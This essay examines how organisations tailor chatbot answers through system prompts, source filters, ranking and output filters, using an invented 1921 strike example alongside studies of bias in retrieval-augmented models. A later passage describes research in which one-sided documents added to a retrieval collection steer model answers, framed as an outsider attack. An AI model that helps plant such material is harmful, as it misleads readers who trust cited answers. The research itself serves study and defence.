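# Customizable truth layers and the ideological tailoring of AI answers

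## What a truth layer is and how it shapes an answer

A truth layer is the set of sources, approved statements and interpretive instructions that an organisation gives a chatbot to treat as correct when it writes an answer. A bank uses one so that its help desk quotes current fees. A ministry, church or political party can use the same tools to make a chatbot answer questions about history, doctrine or policy from its own materials. In both cases, the reader gets fluent prose with references, usually with no sign that someone chose the references beforehand.

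Three parties shape such an answer. The developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains the large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text how to continue a piece of writing. The deployer builds a product on that model and configures it. The user types the question. A company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is when it runs ChatGPT on its own models, but a bank or political party that offers a public chatbot usually hasn't trained the model itself. It works with the settings that the developer offers, and those settings are where an answer can take on a slant.

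### A phrase from business software

Database engineers have long used the term "single source of truth" for an arrangement in which a company stores each fact in one place, staff edit it only there, and every other system looks it up. This addresses a common problem, in which sales and billing each keep a customer list and the lists disagree. In *The Case for a Semantic Layer*, a 2026 briefing from a research centre at MIT, Wixom and colleagues describe a related but more elaborate idea, a semantic layer that sits between a company's data and the people or programs that use it. The layer records what each item means, how it relates to other items and which rules apply. They want it to have an owner who is responsible for its quality. Few companies seem close to that. In the centre's 2024 survey of 349 executives, 21 percent rated their organisation's data curation as somewhat or very well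 developed.

Software vendors carried the idea over to chatbots. Assay's *Every AI Agent Needs a Source of Truth* (2025) uses the term "truth layer" for a governed store that keeps each fact as a separate statement with its source and the date it was last verified. For example, the store might record that the standard plan costs $55 a seat, that the head of revenue approved that price, and when someone last checked it. A promotional article, KMWorld's *Guru*, advertises a similar product as a layer between a company's content and its readers, "human or AI". Mithra AI, the subject of SiliconANGLE's *ShelterZoom subsidiary Mithra launches AI ‘trust infrastructure’ platform* (2026), checks that data is authentic and that the account requesting it has clearance before the data reaches the model. The product in TruthLayer's *Stop AI Hallucinations Before They Reach Users* compares a finished answer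 with source documents and marks each claim as verified, uncertain or unsupported. Most of these sources are marketing, so they are good evidence of how vendors use the phrase but of little else.

In all these products, "truth" means what the company has approved. This works for a price list, because the company sets the price and its approval makes the figure correct. A ministry or trade union cannot make an account of what happened in a street in 1921 correct by approving it, but the software will treat the approved account exactly as it treats the price.

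### What the deployer settles before the search

In an invented example, striking dockers and soldiers clashed in the harbour town of Port Ansel in 1921, and people died. Historians disagree about most of the rest. The country's education ministry and its dockworkers' union now each run a history chatbot on the same model, and a pupil asks both what happened at Port Ansel.

Part of the answer may be set by the model's training, before the pupil types anything. Developers train a base model on general text, then put it through post-training, which changes whether it follows instructions, what it declines to discuss and which phrasing it prefers. A deployer can add another round, called fine-tuning, by training the model on many examples of the answers it wants. The company Contextual AI fine-tuned open-source models to reduce invention, according to Google Cloud's *Contextual AI*, and promises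 customers a model that "will stick to the knowledge sources you give it". The ministry could fine-tune a model on a few thousand approved questions and answers about national history. The model would then tend to write "riot" without being instructed to, and nothing on the pupil's screen would reveal the training. The main obstacle is cost. Tuan (2026), in *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems*, a paper on AI systems that carry out company tasks, calls fine-tuning expensive and tied to one domain.

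The system prompt, a far cheaper method, is a set of standing instructions that the deployer writes once and the software places before every user's message, so that the model processes both as one text. Trivera's *What Happens When AI Knows Your Brand Better Than Your Own Website*, a web agency's account of its own practice, describes the everyday use, in which staff load approved, proofread documents, make them the system's "sole source of truth" and instruct it not to invent an answer that the documents lack. The prompt can also contain approved statements. The ministry's prompt contains the line "Refer to the events of 1921 as the Port Ansel riot," and the union's has the same line with "massacre" in place of "riot".

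A prompt can also include a perspective setting, which makes the model answer from a named tradition or viewpoint. Tuan's platform has one for job roles. A finance chief and a product manager who ask about the same data get different analyses, because each role has its own measures to mention and style of reasoning. Gloo, a technology company that serves churches, offers programmers a similar setting for religious tradition. In the Port Ansel case, the ministry asks for answers in the voice of a guide to the national curriculum, while the union asks for the voice of the labour movement.

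The pupil normally sees none of this text and may be unable to override it. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a design method for company systems, states that a user's preference may never overwrite an authoritative rule. That is sensible for a rule about refunds, but if the ministry's chatbot in Port Ansel worked this way, it might keep using the word "riot" after a pupil asked it to stop.

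Source selection comes next. The deployer lists the sites or documents from which the system may or may not retrieve. For web searches, this takes a line or two of code. OpenAI's programming guide *Web search* includes an example that answers a question about the diabetes drug semaglutide from five medical and public-health sites and blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. Few people would object to that list, but the code would work just as well if the five permitted sites were party newspapers.

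The other large developers offer similar control over what a chatbot reads, but the details differ. Anthropic's *Web search tool* accepts a single section of a site as an entry, and an earlier edition describes an organisation-wide list that an individual request can narrow but not widen. Perplexity, whose technology powers Truth Search AI on Donald Trump's platform Truth Social, uses one parameter both to allow and to exclude sites. According to TanStack, which makes libraries for web programmers, an entry can be a whole top-level domain, so ".gov" alone would limit a search to American government sites. In the forum thread *Search_domain_filter argument for Python API*, a programmer tried to use the parameter to restrict one of Perplexity's Sonar models to three sites on philanthropy and the environment.

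Google's own search tool instead takes a list of sites to exclude, according to Google Cloud's *Grounding API*, and a Google Cloud reference page gives the default limit as 2,000 sites. In the forum thread *How to enable domain filtering in Gemini search grounding?*, the reply to a programmer who wanted to allow only chosen sites was to switch to Vertex AI Search, a separate Google product. Google Cloud's *Grounding with Exa web search* describes another option, a partner's search engine that accepts both a list of sites to allow and a list of sites to exclude.

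| Search tool | Admit only these sites | Exclude these sites | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | `allowed_domains`, inside `filters` | `blocked_domains`, inside `filters` | 100 entries in each list; subdomains count as part of the site |
| Anthropic | `allowed_domains` | `blocked_domains` | one list or the other; a request with both fails |
| Perplexity | `search_domain_filter` | `search_domain_filter`, with a minus sign before each entry | 20 entries; one use or the other |
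| Google Search, through Google Cloud | no matching parameter | `exclude_domains` | 2,000 entries by default |
| Exa, through Google Cloud | `includeDomains` | `excludeDomains` | |

These filters can fail to exclude blocked sites. In *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a programmer reported on OpenAI's forum that blocked sites still appeared among the sources in 13 of 213 test cases, about 6 percent. This was one person's test of one small model, but a deployer who needs certainty would do better to use an approved collection of documents and turn off web search.

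### From the search to the finished answer

Once the lists are in place, the system searches for relevant documents. Many company chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system first fetches documents and then writes an answer from them. For a private collection, software typically cuts each document into passages and converts each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar numbers. It then converts the question in the same way and fetches the passages whose numbers are closest.

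Nearness measures how closely a passage matches the subject of a question and takes no account of whether the passage is right. A passage that calls the dockers rioters is as near to the pupil's question as one that calls them victims. Assay gives the example of a price that rose from $49 to $55 three months ago. The system finds the old price sheet, and the chatbot confidently quotes $49. IBM's *The hidden costs of knowledge fragmentation* similarly warns managers that "retrieval alone cannot make weak knowledge trustworthy".

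The deployer can also influence whether the model searches. OpenAI lets the model decide by default, but a deployer can require a search. Anthropic tells programmers that a system prompt can push its model, Claude, towards searching or answering directly. Users may see a notice that the chatbot is searching, if the deployer has built one, but the rules for when it searches stay in the configuration.

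A search usually returns more than the model needs, so the system has to rank the results and cut some of them. OpenAI's `search_context_size` setting controls how much of the material goes to the model, and can be low, medium or high. In newer versions of Anthropic's tool, Claude writes and runs a small program that filters the results before they enter its context window, the text a model can work from at one time. Company systems often add rules about which sources have more authority. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* criticises simple retrieval for stringing passages together as if all sources had equal standing. It says the owners of the data should approve rules for disagreements between sources, setting out which source prevails or when the system must stop and report the conflict.

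Tuan's platform allows 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for background material. It always adds the description of the role first, then facts about the industry, then the organisation's procedures. When space runs short, it cuts the procedures first and cuts the role description, which sets the perspective, only after everything else.

Ranking is probably the hardest of the controls to detect. Suppose the ministry's permitted list includes the national archive, which holds the full transcript of the 1921 inquiry, including pages of testimony about a wage cut. If the ministry ranks its own textbook first and passes on only the top few passages, the testimony never reaches the model. Even if the ministry published its list of sites, the pupil would not know that the testimony had been left out.

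The model then writes an answer using the prompt, the passages and what it absorbed in training, in proportions that vary with the subject. In 600 trials across five industries, Tuan compared the platform's agents, which had supplied definitions and roles, with agents that lacked them. The supplied material improved the accuracy of business measures (an effect size of .460) and regulatory compliance (.318), but it most improved role consistency (.614), the degree to which an answer kept to the assigned perspective. The gains were largest in Vietnamese banking and insurance, where the model's own knowledge was weakest. Tuan designed the platform, and the trials measured business quality but did not test for slant. If the pattern carries over, a truth layer would influence answers about Port Ansel, which appears little in the model's training data, more than answers about the French Revolution.

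Citations are the part of a truth layer that users see best. OpenAI requires deployers who display web results to show the citations as prominent, clickable links. The deployer's code can also request a `sources` list of every page the model consulted, which is often longer than the list in the answer, and the deployer decides whether to show it to users. Anthropic attaches up to 150 characters of the cited passage to each reference. Parallel, a company whose search engine plugs into Google's Gemini models, tells programmers to build the citations from a data block named `groundingMetadata`, which is missing when Gemini answers without a search. An answer with no links may therefore have come from the model's training alone. Links also show only sources that were let through, and neither OpenAI's guide nor Anthropic's requires deployers to show users which sites they admitted or blocked.

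The last stage is the output filter, software that checks the draft and can release, change or block it. *From Prompts to Contracts* (2026) describes a strict version for companies, in which ordinary program code around the model controls which source-backed claims may enter an answer and validates the result. Not every system has this stage, and Tuan's paper proposes one that the platform had not yet built. The user sees a refusal if the filter blocks an answer, but just a slightly shorter answer if it deletes a sentence.

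### Two answers about Port Ansel

The ministry's chatbot replies: "The Port Ansel riot of 1921 began when striking dockers burned the harbour office. Troops restored order. The government inquiry counted 31 dead."

The union's AI replies: "In the Port Ansel massacre of 1921, soldiers fired on dockers who were striking against a wage cut. The union's burial register names 58 dead. Historians still dispute who fired first."

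| Control point | Words in the ministry's answer | Words in the union's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Approved statement in the system prompt | "riot" | "massacre" |
| Perspective setting | "Troops restored order" | "soldiers fired on dockers" |
| Source selection | "The government inquiry counted 31 dead" | "The union's burial register names 58 dead" |
| Ranking | "burned the harbour office" | "striking against a wage cut" |
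| Output filter | deleted a sentence about the historians' dispute | none in use |

The sentence about the historians came from the model's general training and appeared in both drafts. The ministry's filter removes any statement that the approved documents don't support, which is a normal precaution against made-up claims. Here it removed the only sentence that would have warned the pupil of a controversy. The resulting answer is fully grounded, meaning that the supplied documents support every statement in it. A grounded answer can still be false or incomplete. The union's answer is less well grounded, but it does tell the pupil about the controversy.

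Real answers are harder to separate by source, because a model blends its materials and a word like "troops" could come from the prompt, the textbook or training. Someone with access to the configuration can find out by changing one setting, asking the question again and seeing which words change. The pupil cannot do this, because they see only the finished text and its links.

### What a truth layer is not

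People often confuse three other influences with the deployer's layer. One is bias from the base model's training. If most of what the model learned about 1921 came from newspapers that sided with the government, both chatbots inherit that bias and keep it even if the deployer deletes every instruction and filter. Post-training makes the two harder to separate, because a deployer who fine-tunes a model puts its layer into the same numbers that hold everything else the model has learned. In that case, the useful test is whether an organisation set out to make the model treat particular sources or readings as correct.

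Outsiders who plant material on the web have no access to the prompt or filters of the chatbots they hope to influence, so they change what a search will find instead. Some of this is ordinary marketing. Scrunch's *Introducing Knowledge Studio* (2026) advertises a service that turns a company's internal documents into brand-approved content for AI systems, and invites customers to "steer AI answers" with it. A short list of permitted sites is a fair defence against such material, so deployers can have a legitimate reason to keep one.

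Users can also set a perspective themselves. Someone who asks a general chatbot to explain the strike from a trade unionist's perspective gets an answer much like the union's, from much the same instruction, but this person wrote the instruction and can withdraw it. Menus of perspectives fall in between, because the user picks "labour movement" from a list but the deployer has already decided what that perspective includes.

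## Why a well-sourced answer can still be slanted

The ministry's answer about Port Ansel would pass the check that developers commonly run on a retrieval system. That check measures groundedness, which researchers also call faithfulness. The formula in *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) is a simple fraction:

groundedness = statements that the supplied documents support ÷ all statements in the answer

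A second language model often scores how well the retrieved passages support an answer. In *A Comparative Study of Language Models for Khmer Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering* (2026), the judging model splits an answer into single statements and decides whether the passages support each one. The score is the share of statements it judges to be supported.

*Listen to the Context* (2025), a paper on climate questions, checks faithfulness separately from factuality because the passages supplied to a model can themselves be wrong. Both checks break the answer into claims, fetch evidence and compare the two. The faithfulness check uses the supplied passages as evidence, while the factuality check searches a wider body of knowledge. The researchers assumed that their own knowledge base held the relevant knowledge about the world. If the ministry assumed the same of its archive, its chatbot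 would pass the factuality check too.

Neither check counts what is missing. For that, a tester needs a second fraction, coverage:

coverage = relevant facts in the answer ÷ relevant facts available

Suppose a historian lists ten true, relevant facts about Port Ansel. Two appear in every account: the dockers were on strike, and the army sent soldiers. Four help the government's case: dockers burned the harbour office, stones injured nine soldiers, an officer read out an order to disperse, and the inquiry counted 31 dead. The other four help the union's case: the port company had cut wages, the burial register names 58 dead, most of the wounds were in the back, and the army destroyed its log of the day.

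The ministry's layer allows only sources that contain the first six facts, and the chatbot states all six. Groundedness is 6/6, or 100 percent, but coverage is 6/10, or 60 percent, and the balance of partisan facts is four to none.

| Answer | Statements | Groundedness | Coverage | Government's facts to union's facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided layer | 6, all supported | 100% | 60% | 4 to 0 |
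| Short answer from all sources | 6, all supported | 100% | 60% | 2 to 2 |
| Full answer with one invented detail | 11, of which 10 supported | 91% | 100% | 4 to 4 |

The third answer scores lowest on groundedness, although a pupil would learn most from it. Coverage scores cannot distinguish the first two, because a short answer leaves things out, intentionally or not. A tester therefore needs the balance as well as the groundedness and coverage percentages.

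Coverage also depends on who writes the list. If ministry staff listed the relevant facts using only the ministry's own archive, they would find six, and the one-sided answer would score 100 percent. Context recall, an established measure of retrieval, has the same weakness. It measures whether the retrieved text contains evidence for every statement in a reference answer, so the score depends on who writes that answer.

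### Slant without a false sentence

The ministry's answer has informational bias, which is slant that comes from which true facts an account includes, leaves out or stresses. *In Plain Sight* (Fan, White and colleagues, 2019) studied this bias in 300 news articles, grouped in sets of three, with Fox News, the New York Times and the Huffington Post covering the same event. Annotators marked passages likely to sway a reader's feelings about a person or party, and distinguished informational bias from lexical bias, which is slant in the choice of words. An editor can fix lexical bias by replacing "riot" or "massacre" with "clash" and keeping the rest of the sentence, but changing a word in the ministry's answer would not restore the missing wage cut.

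Of the 1,727 passages that the annotators marked, 1,249, or 72 percent, were informational. One was a Fox report that Democratic candidates who demanded the release of the Mueller report, on Russian interference in the 2016 election, were also collecting email addresses through petitions. In an article about campaign methods, the same detail would be harmless. Nearly half of the informational passages came from inside quotations, where a journalist could let someone else make the point. This matters for chatbots, because a quotation with a link looks like the best-supported sentence in an answer. (Fan and colleagues also counted speculation as informational bias, so their category is somewhat wider than the one used here.)

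The annotators often disagreed about whether a detail was slant or ordinary background. They settled many cases by checking the other two articles, reasoning that a fact another outlet had also reported was probably relevant. The pupil has only one answer and so can't make this comparison.

Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to retrieval systems in *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* and found that models reading left, centre and right articles together reproduced biased facts. Their coverage score counts only shared facts and unbiased ones, with separate scores for the rest. If their annotators judged all eight partisan facts about Port Ansel to be biased, the ministry's answer would get full coverage, with two facts out of two. The other scores would show the slant, because four of the answer's six statements would be biased, and it would contain all of the government's biased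 facts and none of the union's.

### The argument from misplaced trust

A slanted answer does little harm to a reader who expects slant. The case against hidden tailoring is that the reader doesn't expect it, and it runs as follows:

1. Readers take citations as a sign of an impartial search.
2. The truth layer decides what the chatbot can cite.
3. Readers cannot see the layer.
4. So readers give the answer more trust than it has earned.

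Some evidence supports the first premise. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found that citations raised trust even when they were random. But a person can trust an answer with links without having any view about how the search was done. The premise requires a more specific belief about what it means when an answer leaves something out.

Goldberg, a philosopher at Northwestern University, uses the term "no news shortcut" for concluding that something hasn't happened because you would have heard about it. The shortcut is fairly safe if the facts are easy to observe, competent reporters publish them and the reports reach you. Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, extends it to disputes among experts. A layperson may dismiss an objection to expert opinion, reasoning that if it were any good, the experts would have dealt with it, and that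 if they had changed their minds, the layperson would have heard.

A pupil who reads an answer with links can likewise reason that any dispute among historians over what happened at Port Ansel would appear in it. But the ministry's output filter deleted the sentence about the dispute. Levy concedes that people may be unable to tell whether they are right to use this shortcut. He also limits it to subjects of wide public interest, since few news outlets would report a new date for a Bronze Age eruption. The shortcut was therefore already a poor guide to an obscure strike before chatbots existed, but a chatbot answers questions about the strike in the same assured prose, and with the same kind of links, as questions about a famous war.

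The first premise fails when the product is openly partisan. Few people who open a party's newspaper expect an impartial search, and they may be just as cautious with a chatbot that carries the party's name.

A source filter controls which sites an answer links to, apart from the occasional blocked site that slips through, but it controls what the answer says less reliably. In Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, researchers gave Truth Search AI two political quizzes. It cited only a handful of conservative outlets, often linking to articles with little bearing on the question, yet its answers scored left of centre on both quizzes. Multiple-choice quizzes are a crude measure, but anyone who judged these answers by their links would have been wrong about where they came from.

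A perspective setting can also change an answer without changing its sources. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 200,000 invented personas and a political questionnaire, with no documents to retrieve. Adding an explicitly right-wing, authoritarian cue moved all seven in that direction. Left-libertarian cues worked less reliably, and moved three of the four smallest models to the right on economic questions. A truth layer can therefore control the links, the content or both, and the links are poor evidence of whether the content is slanted.

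The words "cannot see" in the third premise are too strong. In *Justified Belief in a Digital Age*, Miller and Record (2013) argued that a belief based on secretly personalised search results is less justified than it would be if the user either knew how the filter worked or consulted other sources. A pupil could do the second by asking a different chatbot, even if the layer stays hidden. Miller and Record also argued that what people ought to check depends on what they are able to check. An adult with a phone can run a second search in a minute, while a pupil on a school network that blocks other chatbots may have no way to do so. Bernardelle and colleagues cite research that users rarely look for alternatives anyway, so the premise is still true of most readers most of the time.

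With these changes to the premises, a narrower conclusion holds. The pupil can reasonably believe each of the six statements, all of which are true. But the pupil also assumes, without good grounds, that nothing important is missing, which the chatbot never claims. That assumption is usually correct when a bank's help desk lists its fees, so the argument has little force against ordinary business uses.

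Standard accounts of testimony have trouble with the seventh statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes a "Vulnerability problem," in which a hearer relies on a speaker's sincerity and reliability without checking the report. The usual response is to ask when a hearer has good reason to think a speaker sincere and competent. Miller and Record object that this doesn't address the filter. Every source that got through could be sincere and competent, and the selection could still mislead.

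A chatbot also lacks a speaker in the ordinary sense. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a language model inherits traces of human testimony, but no speaker takes responsibility for what it produces. The inquiry's members can answer for the figure of 31, but only the ministry could answer for the absence of the figure of 58, and nothing on the pupil's screen connects the ministry to that absence.

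### If no layer is neutral

Defenders of tailoring can reply that every system selects, so singling out the ministry makes no sense. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) sets out the grounds for this. A moderate position is still a position, and saying nothing favours whichever side is already stronger. Nobody can fully know a developer's intentions or foresee an answer's effects, so nobody could certify a system as neutral even if it were. Training data and human raters also introduce biases. Because models generate text partly by chance, a model that is balanced on average can still give a particular reader a slanted answer.

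All of this seems right, but it doesn't make every layer equally slanted. Fisher and colleagues draw on the philosopher Joseph Raz's point that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and a balance of two to two is closer to neutral than four to none. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recounts that John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect, and thought neutrality of effect impossible. A ministry can't stop its history lessons from influencing pupils' politics, but it can decide not to aim at that. The argument from misplaced trust depends on a gap between what readers assume and what the deployer did, not on having a neutral layer to compare with the ministry's. Disclosure can narrow that gap without changing the selection.

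The reply is a stronger objection to the measurements. Someone chose the ten facts about Port Ansel, and a different historian might have chosen twelve. Five annotators working for Lai and colleagues agreed only moderately on whether facts were biased, scoring 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A difference between 60 and 65 percent coverage therefore means very little. The choice of facts is less likely to explain a balance of four to none.

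### Communities that want their own answers

Some people want a tailored answer. A Catholic preparing for confirmation may want to know what the Church teaches, and a survey of world religions would be a poor reply. The default answer isn't neutral for such people either. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, cite studies in which language models often reflect male, White, American, liberal and wealthy perspectives. They argue that a model limited to one outlook is of little use to people who don't share it.

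Their paper is part of work on pluralistic alignment, the attempt to build AI that serves people with differing values, and defines three ways for a model to be pluralistic. An Overton-pluralistic model gives the whole range of reasonable answers, so it would report both death tolls and the dispute. A distributionally pluralistic model matches the spread of opinion in a population. If 70 percent of the country calls the event a "riot", the model does so in 70 percent of its answers. This helps researchers who simulate surveys but is little use to a pupil who asks once. A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from a chosen perspective, as both Port Ansel chatbots do.

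Sorensen and colleagues write the steerable model as M(x, a), where x is the question and a is the perspective. The definition doesn't specify who sets a or whether the reader knows what it is. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes steerable pluralism as "user sovereignty", meaning that the reader sets a. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) applies the same idea to organisations that want a model to follow their own policies, so the organisation sets a. Tailoring is hidden when the reader is given M(x, a) as if it were M(x).

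A community's claim to its own truth layer is therefore strongest when its members set the layer themselves, and weaker when an institution sets it for people who never asked for it. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that a broadly defined perspective can hide differences among the people it represents. The labour movement of 1921 included both revolutionaries and moderates, and someone at the union decided which of them the chatbot would sound like.

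One proposal is to stop claiming neutrality and let users choose from a menu of viewpoints. *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, an essay whose author discloses consulting income from Meta and a16z crypto, describes a prototype that first gives a default answer, written to be neutral, and then offers answers to the same question from declared viewpoints such as libertarian or MAGA. The essay objects to quiet personalisation, in which a model guesses a user's politics and answers to suit. A user who chooses from a menu at least knows that the answer is slanted and roughly which way. In research by the essay's author and two colleagues, Democrats preferred left-leaning answers to right-leaning ones and Republicans the reverse, but both liked neutral answers best, which suggests keeping the default.

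When users choose a viewpoint from a menu, someone still has to decide which viewpoints to include and how to describe them. One commenter asked where the prototype's five viewpoints had come from and noted that social democrats and Greens were missing. The essay suggests that political groups could help write their own entries, which would reduce caricature but might give each group an incentive to leave out embarrassing facts about itself. Fisher and colleagues add that biased models can still sway people who know about the bias. Declaring a viewpoint is more honest than falsely claiming neutrality, but the resulting answer may be just as persuasive.

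OpenAI combines the two approaches. According to OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025), ChatGPT should be objective by default, with settings for tone and custom instructions that "don’t change the facts" but adjust how the model communicates them. This is an incomplete safeguard against slant, because an answer can also be slanted by leaving facts out. The ministry didn't change any facts about Port Ansel, but it used only six of the ten.

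### Criteria for acceptable tailoring

The argument and the replies to it suggest four questions to ask of any tailored chatbot.

One check on a tailored answer is whether it has a label. A useful label appears next to the answer and identifies whose perspective the answer takes and which sources the deployer allowed. "This model can make mistakes" gives neither piece of information. Fisher and colleagues propose a fuller label for politics, modelled on food nutrition labels, with separate entries for different kinds of bias and their sources. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) think that links to sources are not enough. They want a system to be able to state how it vetted its sources, how much weight it gave to conflicting evidence and what would overturn its conclusion.

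Readers can see a label disclosing an answer's perspective and still have no say in it, so whether they picked that perspective and can switch it off is a separate question.

Even a partisan answer can mention that others dispute a contested point, as the union's chatbot did in one short sentence. That sentence appears just where readers would otherwise wrongly take silence to mean that nobody disagrees. But the dispute has to be real. Fisher and colleagues warn against giving weak views equal standing, and Marchal and colleagues want systems to explain why a debate exists and to recognise when scientists have reached a firm consensus despite a loud fringe.

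The last is access to alternatives, Miller and Record's second remedy. The reader should be able to reach sources outside the layer without unusual effort, preferably through a link in the answer.

Three invented products show how the criteria work together.

| | Catechism tutor | School chatbot | Government information line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | parish and catechism named beside each answer | "History Helper", with no sponsor | department's name, but no list of sources |
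| User's choice | adults sign up for it | pupils must use it in class | no other office gives official answers |
| Contested points | notes where other churches disagree | filter deletes disputes | gives the department's view only |
| Access to alternatives | links to other churches' sites | school network blocks other chatbots | open web, but no outside links |

The catechism tutor is acceptable, and its label both warns people and changes which facts are relevant to their questions. When someone asks what the Church teaches about purgatory, the relevant facts are about Church teaching, and a layer built from a single tradition can cover them all. The label doesn't provide this protection for questions outside doctrine, such as how many people the Spanish Inquisition executed. The relevant facts there include the work of secular historians, and the tutor should use that work or send the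 reader to it. A child enrolled by their parents also has less choice than the table suggests.

The school chatbot fails on all four counts, and it is deceptive even if nobody at the ministry meant it to be. A chatbot can follow a curriculum without deceiving pupils. Every school selects what it teaches, and a printed textbook does so openly, with its publisher's name on the cover. The ministry could fix most of this in an afternoon by naming itself and the curriculum on the screen and letting statements about historians' disagreements through the filter. Making the chatbot optional would take longer, and would matter less once pupils could see whose account they were reading.

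Whether the government information line should rely only on the department's own material depends on what the caller asks. The department sets the deadline for a benefit claim, so its page is the right source, and a second opinion would only confuse people. The department shouldn't be the only source on whether last year's benefit cut increased poverty, but the same layer would answer that from the department's press releases, under the same name and in the same tone. The line could decline such questions and link to independent research. It should decline only a narrow range of questions, though, and still tell claimants how to appeal against the cut, because Fisher and colleagues point out that refusals can also keep people from learning their rights.

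## Laboratory tests of how models use slanted sources

The Port Ansel example depends on both chatbots reproducing the slant of their layers exactly, but real models are less predictable. Researchers test them by asking the same question with different documents or instructions and measuring how the answer changes.

### Models that read every side

Lai and colleagues used a test set called PoliFrameQA (November 2026) to find that models given all sides still repeat biased facts. They started with 3,066 trios of American news articles, one each from the left, centre and right, collected by AllSides, a company that rates the political lean of news outlets. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote one question for each trio, and the researchers kept a trio only if each article alone contained an answer to the question. That left 1,907 questions and 5,721 articles. One question asks how Dan Bishop's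 association with Donald Trump influenced his victory in a North Carolina congressional election.

GPT-4o-mini then answered every question three times, using a different article each time, and software split the answers into about 71,400 individual facts. About 47,000 counted as shared because more than one side reported them. For each of the rest, the labeller compared the fact with the other two articles and judged whether including it could sway a reader. Of these, about 5,200 got the "biased" label and 19,200 did not.

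Human annotators labelled a sample, and software labelled the rest. Two annotators agreed 83.5 percent of the time on whether facts matched across articles, and the software matched the human consensus about as often. Bias was harder to judge. The software's agreement with the annotators' combined verdict was 0.45, where 1 is perfect, while a typical annotator's agreement with the others was about 0.35. These labels can support a comparison between models, but they are weak evidence about any particular sentence.

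Besides coverage, Lai and colleagues use two measures of bias:

bias ratio = biased facts in the answer ÷ all facts in the answer

selective bias = one side's biased facts in the answer ÷ all of that side's biased facts

Of the five models in the main test, GPT-4o-mini had the highest coverage, at 59 percent, and the highest bias ratio. Meta's Llama 2 7B had the lowest bias ratio, at 7.6 percent, with coverage of about 48 percent. But it still repeated between 55 and 60 percent of each side's biased facts, so it wasn't filtering out the bias.

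It is less clear which side's slant the models amplify. The four models other than GPT-4o-mini, which had written the reference answers, all repeated a larger share of the right's biased facts than of the centre's, by 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points. But the margin of error for each model's difference includes zero, and generating the answers again could move one side's score by as much as 7 points. Several newer models repeated the centre's biased facts most. The safer conclusion is that models pass on biased facts from all sides.

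Newer and larger models did no better. Across eight models released between 2023 and 2025, the bias ratio stayed between 7.9 and 12 percent. In both the Llama and Qwen families, a model about ten times as large repeated more biased facts from every side.

Lai and colleagues also tried four ways to reduce the bias, using 500 of the questions. Two changed only the prompt, and two trained the model further on pairs of answers graded for bias.

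| Method | Llama 2 7B: coverage | Llama 2 7B: bias ratio | Qwen2 7B: coverage | Qwen2 7B: bias ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 7.9% | 54.0% | 10.0% |
| Prompt that defines left, centre and right reporting and asks for balance | 43.7% | 7.0% | 44.8% | 7.1% |
| Prompt with a short instruction to be neutral | 43.7% | 6.7% | 42.8% | 6.7% |
| Reinforcement learning from a model that scores answers | 40.4% | 6.4% | not tested | not tested |
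| Direct training on the graded pairs | 22.8% | 2.6% | 20.6% | 2.4% |

Direct training greatly lowered the bias ratio, but it also shortened answers and reduced their coverage. It rewarded answers that repeated fewer biased facts, and a model can achieve that by stating fewer facts of any kind. Lai and colleagues also report that selective bias rose for all three sides after this training. That is hard to reconcile with the shorter answers and lower bias ratio, so the loss of coverage is the firmer result.

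This test was easier than working from a one-sided truth layer, because the models had sources from both sides and only had to choose well between them. In the Port Ansel example, that would mean having both the inquiry report and the burial register, which the ministry's chatbot never does.

### Models that read mostly one side

*Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested a setup closer to the ministry's layer. For 210 controversial questions, the researchers added factual but one-sided documents to the collection. A separate model scored each answer as +1 for support, 0 for neutral or −1 for opposition, and the researchers averaged the scores. When the added documents made up about 19 percent of the material on a topic, all four models, each from a different company, moved towards the favoured side. The answers moved further as the researchers added more documents.

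Yang and colleagues present this as an attack by an outsider, but a deployer could get the same effect by choosing which documents to load. A model that follows its sources closely, as most deployers want, is more likely to pass on the slant of those sources.

Their remedy is software that sorts the retrieved documents by stance and gives the model two in favour, two against and one neutral, along with an instruction to avoid bias. This moved the average score 0.11 to 0.35 points closer to zero on a scale from −1 to +1. The method adds little delay, but it can only balance documents that are in the collection. It could not put the burial register beside the inquiry report unless the ministry had allowed the register into the collection.

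*MillStone* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) put human-written arguments directly into the prompt instead of having models retrieve them. It asked nine leading models to take a side on 107 disputed American issues after reading no arguments, a balanced set, a set split three to one, or arguments from one side only. All nine changed their stance on many issues. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's xAI, moved most readily, scoring 39 percent above the median. Claude Opus 4 often refused to give a view when it had no arguments to read, including 83 percent of the time on gun control. It refused much less often when given any arguments, even balanced ones. A deployer's documents may therefore affect whether a chatbot takes a side at all.

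The models seem to respond to the substance of the arguments and not just to a partisan tone. The 2026 paper *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* found that one-sided arguments steered answers towards their viewpoint, but the effect was noticeably weaker when the researchers replaced them with arguments about a different question.

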